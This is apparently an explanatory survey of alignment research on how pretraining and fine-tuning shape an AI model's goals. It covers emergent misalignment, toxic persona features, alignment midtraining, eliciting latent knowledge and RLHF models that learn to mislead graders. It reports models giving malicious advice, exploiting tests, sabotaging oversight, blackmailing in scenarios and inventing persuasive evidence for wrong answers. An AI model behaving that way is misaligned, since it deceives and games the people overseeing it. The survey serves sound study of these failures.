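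Changing the fine-tuning seed had much less effect. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation in the test score. The successes depended on the combination of initial weights and order of examples, since keeping either one and changing the other usually removed the advantage.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found similar persistence in larger language models. The researchers swapped instruction data between pretrained models and measured their cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that they share with people. The models kept most of the biases from their own pretraining, regardless of which instruction data they were fine-tuned on. The two studies suggest that pretraining leaves lasting tendencies, some of which a developer could not predict from the pretraining text.

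Yang and Park also pretrained models without any statements connecting a city in the Americas with a city elsewhere. After fine-tuning on the angle task, none of 30 runs generalized to mixed questions. To try to fix this, they trained such models on statements that did connect the two groups, covering all seven of the original pretraining tasks. The two maps spread into each other but did not merge, and none of 25 runs generalized.

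This result is worse than Theorem 4.1 would suggest. In logistic regression, later data completely override the starting weights in every direction they cover. Here the later data supplied exactly the missing relations, but the models still could not use them for the new task. If web text rarely connects two ideas, ordinary fine-tuning on later examples may not make up for it.

The experiment measures a skill rather than a goal, and most of it uses very small models in a synthetic world. Yang and Park checked part of it on Pythia, a family of public language models that includes ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. They taught the models invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in, then asked which country the person lives in. On people for whom the models had never practised this step, scores across runs ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million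 parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. These scores vary less than those in the synthetic world. Nobody has repeated the test with dozens of frontier models because each pretraining run would cost too much.

In the one repair that worked, Yang and Park trained models with a poor joint map to match the internal activations of a model with a good one, first on ordinary pretraining text and then throughout fine-tuning. Two poor models rose from under 10% on the mixed questions to 27% and 28%, and a model whose pretraining had kept the groups apart reached 32%. Training the poor models to copy the good model's outputs instead had no such effect, even though the models' answers became more alike. The method therefore requires a model that has already learned the missing relation in pretraining, and no such model would exist for a distinction absent from human text.

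## Characters from web text that compete with the intended goal

Human text also contains many characters, so more varied text creates some ambiguities about the intended goal while resolving others. If a character would act as the fine-tuning examples do, the model may learn to act like that character instead of pursuing the intended goal. The CoinRun agents could confuse the coin only with something else in the game. A language model trained on polite, accurate answers might learn to follow its developers' instructions, but it might also learn to act like an agreeable person from the web, who would mostly give the same answers.

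### Reward models and the $100 offer

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this on reward models, which score answers and often replace human graders in fine-tuning. People can check a reward model only on questions they can judge themselves, so developers have to hope that it applies the same standard to harder ones. The researchers fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model, to pick which of two answers better followed an instruction, then tested them on a different kind of question. They built 69 of these distribution shifts, each pairing a training set with a different kind of test set.

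In one impressive result, the largest version of the model, with 30 billion parameters, picked the right answer to 84% of questions about US history after training only on Python programming. Guessing would give 50%. This could mean that the model had learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction.

But the researchers also wrote questions that separate following an instruction from behaviour that usually goes with it. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to use all capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and they repeated human misconceptions. The training examples included no offers like the $100, so they were as consistent with the many people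 on the internet who would take the money as with an obedient assistant.

The models could tell the answers apart, but the ordinary training examples had not led them to use that ability. After Clymer and colleagues trained them directly on a few hundred examples of the test task, the models got nearly everything right on most of the test sets.

Part of the explanation is perplexity, which is low for text to which a language model assigns a high probability. The researchers compared their reward models with a simple rule that always picks the answer with the lower perplexity under the pretrained model. The reward models tended to do badly on the same shifts as this rule, with a correlation of 0.7. The largest reward model picked the lower-perplexity answer on 70% of test examples, but the answer that followed the instruction on only 66%.

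Low perplexity could be an ordinary proxy that the models picked up in fine-tuning. Right answers are easier to predict because there are fewer ways to be right than wrong. In the training sets, choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity was right 78% of the time for the shifts that were merely extreme and 67% for those that probed for particular failures. But if the models had learned this rule there, they should have copied its mistakes most closely after training on the sets where it worked best. The correlation between how well the rule worked in a training set and how closely the models copied its mistakes was only 0.2.

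Clymer and colleagues suggest another explanation, for which they have only weak evidence. A model may more readily learn features that are common in pretraining text, such as the manner of a helpful or agreeable person. Answers with that manner also tend to have low perplexity, so the reward models and the perplexity rule would make many of the same mistakes. Warstadt and colleagues measured this kind of starting preference for grammatical features, but here it would work against the developers.

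Larger models did better on the extreme shifts, but on average they did no better on the shifts that probed for particular failures. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the perplexity rule. The researchers collected 15 difficult shifts into a benchmark and tried seven methods on it. The best method searches for a direction in the model's internal activity that marks good answers. On average, it closed about a quarter of the gap between the perplexity rule and the best score the model could reach with training on the test task, while ordinary fine-tuning closed about a twelfth. On 6 of the 15 shifts, the best method's accuracy was still close to chance or worse.

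LLaMA is much less capable than the models of late 2026, and a reward model scores answers but doesn't write them. Newer experiments have found that characters also influence assistants that write their own answers.

### Narrow training that brings out a whole character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced and extended this result at OpenAI. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and asked it for quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

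The effect also occurs with characters that aren't malicious. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses another experiment, one of a family of results known as weird generalization, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for most of the 1880s. The training examples were equally consistent with "use old names for birds" and "answer like someone from the nineteenth century", and the second lesson applies to far more than birds.

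Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Written examples of bad advice might carry other traces of the model that wrote them, whereas a reward is only a single number. If so little information can make a model broadly malicious, the model probably already had something like a malicious character. The written reasoning of some models even included references to one, such as a "bad boy" persona.

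The researchers looked for this character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They compared the features before and after harmful fine-tuning and found one they call the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, the misalignment subsided. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

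The good character is also easy to bring back. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Other kinds of bad training had milder effects. Models that learned to exploit the tests in real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

### From stories about villains to villainous answers

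Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked which web pages such a character might come from. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17 to 35% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then looked for features that fine-tuning had made more active. Strengthening just one of these features in a model fine-tuned only on good advice could produce misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than harmful fine-tuning did. Strengthening features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no such effect.

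The companies behind these models have not published their pretraining data, so the researchers searched a million documents from an open collection of web text. The documents that most strongly activated the harmful features were often about villains and domination. This fits the finding in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer a model after fine-tuning.

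But Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the villainous documents themselves did not reliably make the models misaligned, while fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This would be expected if described cases affect a model's behaviour less directly than rewarded ones. However, we can't tell from the experiment whether the question-and-answer form was responsible, because the wording also came from a model, which may have mattered too.

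### Fine-tuning as the selection of a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic combine many of these results into one account. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and machines that appear in its training text. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They recommend predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question.

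In a strict version of this idea, fine-tuning works like updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious. Suppose also that an honest programmer leaves a serious flaw in 2% of answers and a malicious one in 80%. Each flawed answer then shifts the odds towards malice by a factor of 40. After one flawed answer, the odds are 25 to 1 in favour of honesty, and after two they are 1.6 to 1 in favour of malice.

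A careless programmer would also explain the flaws. If that programmer introduces flaws in half of all answers, a single flawed answer hardly distinguishes carelessness from malice. But 20 flawed answers in a row favour malice by a factor of about 12,000, because a careless programmer would get some right. A training set in which every answer is flawed therefore fits malice much better than carelessness.

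The same arithmetic explains a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers change the training questions so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. An honest programmer would then write it as readily as a malicious one, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. Models trained on this version don't become broadly misaligned, even though the code in the answers is the same.

Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong. It also fits the measured rates poorly. Under it, thousands of flawed answers should make the malicious character almost certain, but most answers from the models Vetter's team fine-tuned were not misaligned. Real training changes a model in small steps and stops early, so the calculation explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

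A model can also draw on what people have written about AI. The Anthropic researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Writing about AI takeover often uses the example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and the researchers find it very implausible that fine-tuning rewarded such a goal. The prompt already implied a secret goal, so the result does not show that Claude pursued one, but it suggests that a model might take a goal from writing about AI if its training left one unspecified.

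Some evidence fits the account less well. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. It put 88% on heads, which meant the probability problem, and 1% on tails. The pretrained model behind it typically put about 50% on each side of such coins. The model was writing the user's words, so a preference from fine-tuning had affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and think it may explain less as the amount of reinforcement learning grows.

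*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) challenges the idea that bad training replaces the Assistant with a familiar villain. Several models filled in a questionnaire on moral values while playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. The characters scored low on care and fairness, even when they scored the maximum on loyalty, authority or purity. None of the characters' answers matched those of models trained on insecure code. The paper interprets this mismatch as a sign that such training makes the Assistant character break down. Eight characters are a tiny sample of those on the web, but the result suggests that a few lurid answers are not enough to identify which character a model is playing.

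### How far a habit spreads

Fine-tuning may change a character in only one setting, but the change can also spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention a chatbot that was rewarded for metaphors about creatures while playing a nerdy character, and later brought up goblins in unrelated conversations. They propose that a model has a default character, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, which influences all its other characters. If so, training that changes the default should affect the model's behavior everywhere, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different character should have more limited effects.

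To test this, they fine-tuned two small models on four habits, including flattery and exploiting the tests in coding tasks, under 15 prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

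A correlation could have other causes, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did by default, then trained it to flatter users under that prompt. Without the first step, the model flattered users 26 percentage points more often under the playful prompt than under others. With the first step, the difference was 6 points, so the flattery had spread much more to other prompts.

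In the accounts example, suppose every training report came with the same instructions. The reports would then fit both "file what the reviewer approves when these instructions appear" and "be the kind of assistant that files what the reviewer approves". Under this model, the second is more likely when the instructions are close to the default.

Zhao and colleagues reduced test exploitation during reinforcement learning by penalizing the model when its responses moved away from those of a reference character. Without the penalty, the model exploited the tests in 42 to 55% of cases, depending on the prompt. With it, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt they evaluated, and the model still became more accurate at the task. The penalty helps only if the reference character is good.

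### Adding better characters to the text

If models draw on the AI characters in their training text, developers could add better ones. Marks and colleagues recommend this especially for traits that human characters rarely need, such as being comfortable with shutdown or cooperating with many copies of oneself. *Alignment Pretraining* is the most direct test of the general idea. It varied the training text about AI, then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for many goals. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

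The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Other language models wrote them in forms such as news articles and science fiction, and each described an AI in a situation like the one in a test question. The researchers added no matching documents for a second group of questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

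| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI. The benefit extended to questions without matching documents, but the effect of the bad examples did not. After fine-tuning, with a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers trained only one model per condition, and chance alone had large effects in Yang and Park's experiments, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

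OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used the same documents to train a larger pretrained model, about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, or about 340 million tokens (words and pieces of words), and a second on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this step, called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

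On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. The order disappeared in more realistic tests. In the chat tests, some of which were based on real ChatGPT traffic, the two models trained on documents about AIs scored about the same, with two exceptions. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs behaved better in a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored better on concern for human well-being. In agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks and has opportunities to cheat or break rules secretly, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

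### Why the two experiments differ

*Alignment Pretraining* mainly measured misalignment with short two-choice questions, because its models were too weak for long tasks. OpenAI also found an effect on these questions, the only kind of test the two experiments share, but it faded as the tests became less like the documents. A fall from 45% to 9% may therefore be a real change in how a model expects an AI to choose in a described dilemma, but only weak evidence of what the model does during a coding task.

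The amount of text is a less convincing explanation, although OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few. The original experiment used about 5.5 billion, but when its researchers added only about 500 million at the end of pretraining, the model still chose the misaligned action just 15% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 13% for the full amount. The amount of other text the model was trained on may matter more, and an o4-mini-sized model was probably trained on far more than the 550 billion tokens used for the smaller ones.

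The training that followed also differed. *Alignment Pretraining* used example answers and preferences between answers, including some about safety, but not the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. OpenAI used a lot of that reinforcement learning and reports that the effects of the documents tended to disappear during it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always erase such effects, however. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) used synthetic document finetuning, which changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents that resemble pretraining text. Some of the documents discussed the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe Claude's character, and others were fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together they reduced the rate at which a model blackmailed someone in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were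 not about blackmail. In a related experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents, whereas OpenAI's training rewarded only success at the task.

The documents also differed. OpenAI's described unnamed or invented AIs choosing between two options, while Anthropic's explained the character of the assistant that the model would become. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about the values their developers want. No published experiment has given one model both kinds of document and both kinds of reinforcement learning, which would be necessary to tell these explanations apart.

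In OpenAI's chat tests, both kinds of document led to scores at least as high as no documents. Similarly, in the original study, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often after fine-tuning than the one trained on ordinary text. Neither experiment was designed to look for this pattern. Perhaps training on text about misbehaviour helps a model learn more quickly to avoid it. OpenAI also raises the less welcome possibility that documents about AI safety make a model better at recognizing when someone is testing it.

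### When later examples disagree with the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, come closest to testing whether added text can determine if a model learns an intended goal or a proxy. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk could follow a charter, which shares out the work by rules about qualifications and turns, or hire the cheapest crews. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and another on text about clerks who maximize profit. They then trained both on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the two aims always led to the same choice.

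When the researchers later separated the aims, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximized profit 92% of the time. So the documents can determine which aim a model learns when the assignments fit both equally well, as pretraining did for Warstadt's grammar rules. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other aim, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time and the second maximized profit 46% of the time.

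When asked about the charter in conversation, the first model still endorsed it as often as it had without the 164 conflicting examples, so an interview would not have revealed that its behaviour had changed. Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence, even when every assignment fitted both aims. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on example answers, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew.

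The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning assignments demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it had not. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced every document that showed a clerk applying those two rules with general descriptions of clerks who follow them. Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones the researchers used. Still, the results offer a plausible explanation for OpenAI's findings, since training that rewards solving mathematics and coding problems could easily include a few cases that favour winning over behaving well.

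Fine-tuning examples can also show more clearly which character they come from. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant passed up an opportunity to misbehave, much like those in their tests. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. An assistant that passes up an opportunity may be principled, or it may not have noticed the opportunity. An answer that gives the reason helps rule out the second explanation.

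The researchers suspect that models fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that safety training barely covers. In one test that supports this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. They don't expect better stories or reasons to stop a model from learning to exploit its graders if the training tasks reward it.

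## Human approval and actual intent

A model that exploits its grader wins approval for work that the developers would reject if they understood it. Approval and intent differ wherever the grader is wrong, and AI safety researchers expect them to stay confounded more often than any other proxy and goal. The argument is clearest for a model that answers questions, because its developers intend it to report what it believes but can reward only the answers that look right to them.

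### Two ways to answer a question about a diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video, and the AI carries out the plans whose videos they like. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. If one of these would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, the video would still look perfect and people would approve the plan, even though they meant to keep the diamond.

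The predictor must represent the swap in some way to predict what the camera would show afterwards. The researchers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If its answers were honest, people would reject the plan, and their approval would match their intent much better. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report information it has about things hidden from the person asking.

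The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues think this might work, but two reporters would get every training question right. One translates the predictor's picture of the vault into human terms. The other works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and gives that answer. They disagree only when a plan fools people, in which case the first reports the theft and the second says the diamond is safe.

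The 2021 report calls the reporter that copies human conclusions a "human simulator". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the broader term "evaluation simulator", because the grader may also be a program or another model. An evaluation simulator gives the answer its grader would judge correct rather than the answer it believes.

Even a perfectly honest reporter would leave part of the problem of intent unsolved. It could tell people that the diamond is gone, but not what they want. Their behaviour alone does not determine what they want either.

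### Errors that nobody discovered

In 1912, the collector Charles Dawson presented fragments of a skull from Piltdown, in southern England, as the remains of an early human ancestor. Many experts accepted them until 1953, when tests showed that they were a forgery combining a human skull with an ape's jaw. Today's web text includes both the early papers and the exposure, just as it includes both Enron's accounts and the exposure of that fraud. Text written before 1953 would contain some doubts about the skull but not the exposure.

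Today's text likewise can't correct errors that today's experts haven't discovered, because someone has to find an error before writing about it. The text separates the truth from what people believed earlier and from what careless or badly informed people believe, but not from what the best-informed people have concluded so far.

Text teaches the general idea of an undiscovered truth. For example, a novel can tell readers who committed a murder that no character ever solves. But the novelist knows the answer, so the novel contains no examples of facts hidden from everyone.

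Undiscovered errors can also affect the text a model is trained on. If a program has a bug that nobody has noticed, its published output may still be wrong, and a model that predicts the output well has to represent what the program really does. A model could therefore learn facts that no person knows. But the text contains no examples of somebody stating such a fact in answer to a question, which is what developers want the model to do.

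*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how a model might acquire a concept of truth from text. The researchers trained a very small language model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Telling true statements from false ones therefore helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorized individual facts, and over a longer period it developed an internal direction that separated the two. Experiments on pretrained language models fitted this pattern.

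This mechanism gives a model a concept of truth without a grader, but it depends on false statements appearing mostly alongside other false statements. An error that all the experts share appears in good textbooks, surrounded by true statements, so the mechanism doesn't lead the model to class it as false.

### When the grader makes learnable mistakes

The example of the engineer who labels code shows what happens when such errors enter fine-tuning. In the formal version by Friedl and colleagues, Y is the right answer to a question, E is the grader's best judgement of that answer, and D is the model's answer. The model gets a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. It cannot see E before it answers, so it does best by giving the answer it thinks the grader most probably judged to be right.

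An honest model gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. It can still be wrong, just as an honest football referee can be wrong after trusting a mistaken linesman. But if the model is sufficiently capable and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are also true, so correct feedback rewards honesty.

The grader's mistakes are learnable if, for at least one question in training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

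argmax_y P(E = y | observations) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | observations).

Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code, of which 40 contain a race condition, a bug that appears only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order. The engineer notices 4 of these, approves the other 36 and labels everything else correctly. A model that reports all 40 bugs matches 964 of the labels, while a model that predicts the engineer's verdict approves all 40 pieces and matches 996.

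If the engineer passes only 16 of the 40, the honest model agrees with 984 labels and one that calls them all correct agrees with 976. Honesty scores best if the model can't predict which 16 the engineer will miss. But if those 16 were all in long files, which the engineer reads less carefully, and the other 24 were in short ones, a model can agree with all 1,000 labels by reporting the bugs only in short files. A stronger model may therefore learn to predict mistakes that a weaker one can't.

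Theorem 5.1 states that if the grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator. An agent maximizes reward by giving the grader's most probable verdict. For some question, this differs from the most probable truth, and an agent this capable has an accurate enough model of the world to distinguish the two. The theorem shares the assumptions of Richens and Everitt's theorems, including that the answer affects only the reward. It applies to agents that earn the highest possible reward, and real training usually stops before that point.

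### Feedback that made wrong answers more convincing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment on how imperfect graders affect real models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from a reward based on people's judgements. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem.

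For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and another trained on people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task. For the programs, they imitated a human grader by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. This reward's correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

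They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after this training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten minutes per program. Each group judged both versions' answers to 250 questions or problems and was paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
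|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more correct. In the middle row, people judging between two options were right less than half the time. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, a program that misled people passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program, whose error was easier to find, passed 58%.

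When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to have come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. Both models had been pretrained on large amounts of text, including many examples of persuasive people who were wrong, but this did not prevent the problem.

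The experiment does not show that the models knew their answers were wrong. They had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and may often have defended wrong answers without knowing they were wrong. The researchers also tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly recognized flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but this one did little better than chance. This result could mean that the models didn't know about their errors or that the probe failed to detect that knowledge.

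The experiment also depended on errors that people can discover, because the researchers could measure how often hurried people were wrong only by comparing their judgments with more careful checks. Three to five people with no time limit provided the right answers to the reading questions, and the researchers used an average of 34 tests to determine whether a program was correct.

### Why a correct label restores the tie

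Developers could try to avoid the problem by training only on questions that the grader always judges correctly. Theorem 5.2 covers this case, assuming that the grader would still make mistakes in other situations and that the training method does not favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training. Answering honestly and matching the grader's verdicts then earn the same reward on every training question, so by Lemma 1 the method may produce an evaluation simulator. Neither result establishes how likely this is.

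Adding separating cases creates the same dilemma as adding the 20 company reports. When code contains a bug that the engineer would miss, the engineer's label is wrong, and the evaluation simulator fits it better than the honest model does. If a colleague who planted the bug labels the code correctly instead, the honest model fits the label no better than a model that predicts the verdict of whoever sets the label, given what that person knows.

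A label can therefore distinguish giving the true answer from giving the answer one person would approve, but not from giving the answer the labeling process would approve. Replacing people with instruments does not remove this problem. For example, if a test program sets the label, the rival goal is to give whatever answer the program would accept, even where the program has a bug.

Christiano and colleagues follow this pattern through several improvements. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer and then labels what really happened. The operator may know a hundred ways to tamper with the camera and use one that the observer doesn't check. A reporter that imitates the observer will miss the tampering and fail. A reporter that considers everything a person could think of will check all hundred and pass, but it will miss an attack that relies on physics unknown to people.

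The next step is to let AI assistants teach the operator new science. The rival reporter then answers as the best-informed people would, and fails only where the predictor has learned something that they and their assistants have not. The researchers expect such gaps because training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation people can follow. In a last variation, people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best. If that picture contained nothing they recognized as a diamond, they could no longer label the answers.

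These steps still help, because each one removes an evaluation simulator that would have made more mistakes than the next. A model might be safe enough for many tasks if it reliably gave the answers that a team of careful experts would give with plenty of time and good tools. The dilemma matters most for a model whose plans even such a team could not check.

Labels that correct the mistakes of experts from different periods might also help, but they would not separate truth from current opinion. Suppose developers train a model on questions that experts answered wrongly in 1850, 1900 and 1950, with today's answers as the labels. A model that repeated the experts' answers from any one of those years would not match all the labels, but a model that gave the answers people accept today would match them as well as one that gave true answers.

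### Rewarding more than the answer

Theorem 5.2 does not rule out methods that examine how a model arrives at its answers. Two reporters may give identical answers but do very different calculations, so a method that penalizes one kind of calculation can favor one reporter over the other. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties and, for each, look for a case in which it would fail.

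One idea is to favour simple reporters, since an honest reporter only has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, while an evaluation simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translation may become more complex as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like ours, whereas the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, the evaluation simulator could therefore be simpler than the honest reporter.

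Another idea is to favour fast reporters. An honest reporter can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while an evaluation simulator has to redo the reasoning from a human point of view. This fails if human reasoning about the training questions is easy to imitate and the predictor's conclusions are spread across a huge number of variables. The researchers consider this problem less serious, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might keep honest reporters faster.

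Developers could also compare answers across situations. If two plans are nearly identical but only one makes the tampering visible, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case can be identified as an evaluation simulator. But a more elaborate evaluation simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent wherever people might check. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. An evaluation simulator could earn this reward by using that state to generate random numbers and choosing among believable stories with them.

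In this research, a method counts as a failure if anyone can describe one plausible model that defeats it. That standard is sensible for someone who wants a method that works for any future AI, but it doesn't measure how often a method would fail in practice. In 2021, Paul Christiano put the chance that a method meeting this standard exists at perhaps 50%.

### Would pretraining favour the truth?

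A preference left over from pretraining could also break the tie. Theorem 5.2 shows only that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty. It doesn't rule out a strong tendency towards honesty, which would still be valuable.

Pretraining could favour either tracking the facts or predicting human approval. Facts explain more of the text than any one person's opinion of them. A bug affects the program's output, users' complaints and the eventual repair, while an engineer's mistaken approval affects little besides the review. But people wrote most of the text, so pretraining also gives a model a great deal of practice at predicting what people will say. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse the predictor's existing model of human behaviour, which would make it even easier to simulate human evaluation. Their main argument does not rely on this, because they think a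 reporter could learn to model people anyway.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known experiment on this question. At OpenAI, they used small language models as stand-ins for fallible human graders. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the large model's accuracy with that of its supervisor and with what it achieved when trained on correct labels. The share of the gap it recovered is

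(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the first student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the second student. A student that perfectly simulated the supervisor's evaluations would recover none of it, because it would repeat every mistake.

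Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, including ethics, common sense and inference, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisors, roughly at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered about 25% on the typical task. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when the two models were close in size. On the task closest to alignment, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

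Adding a term to the training objective raised the figure from 25% to nearly 80%. The term rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. This reinforces whatever the student already leans towards, which helps if it leans towards the truth but could do harm if it leans towards a common human mistake. The method did not work well in every setting.

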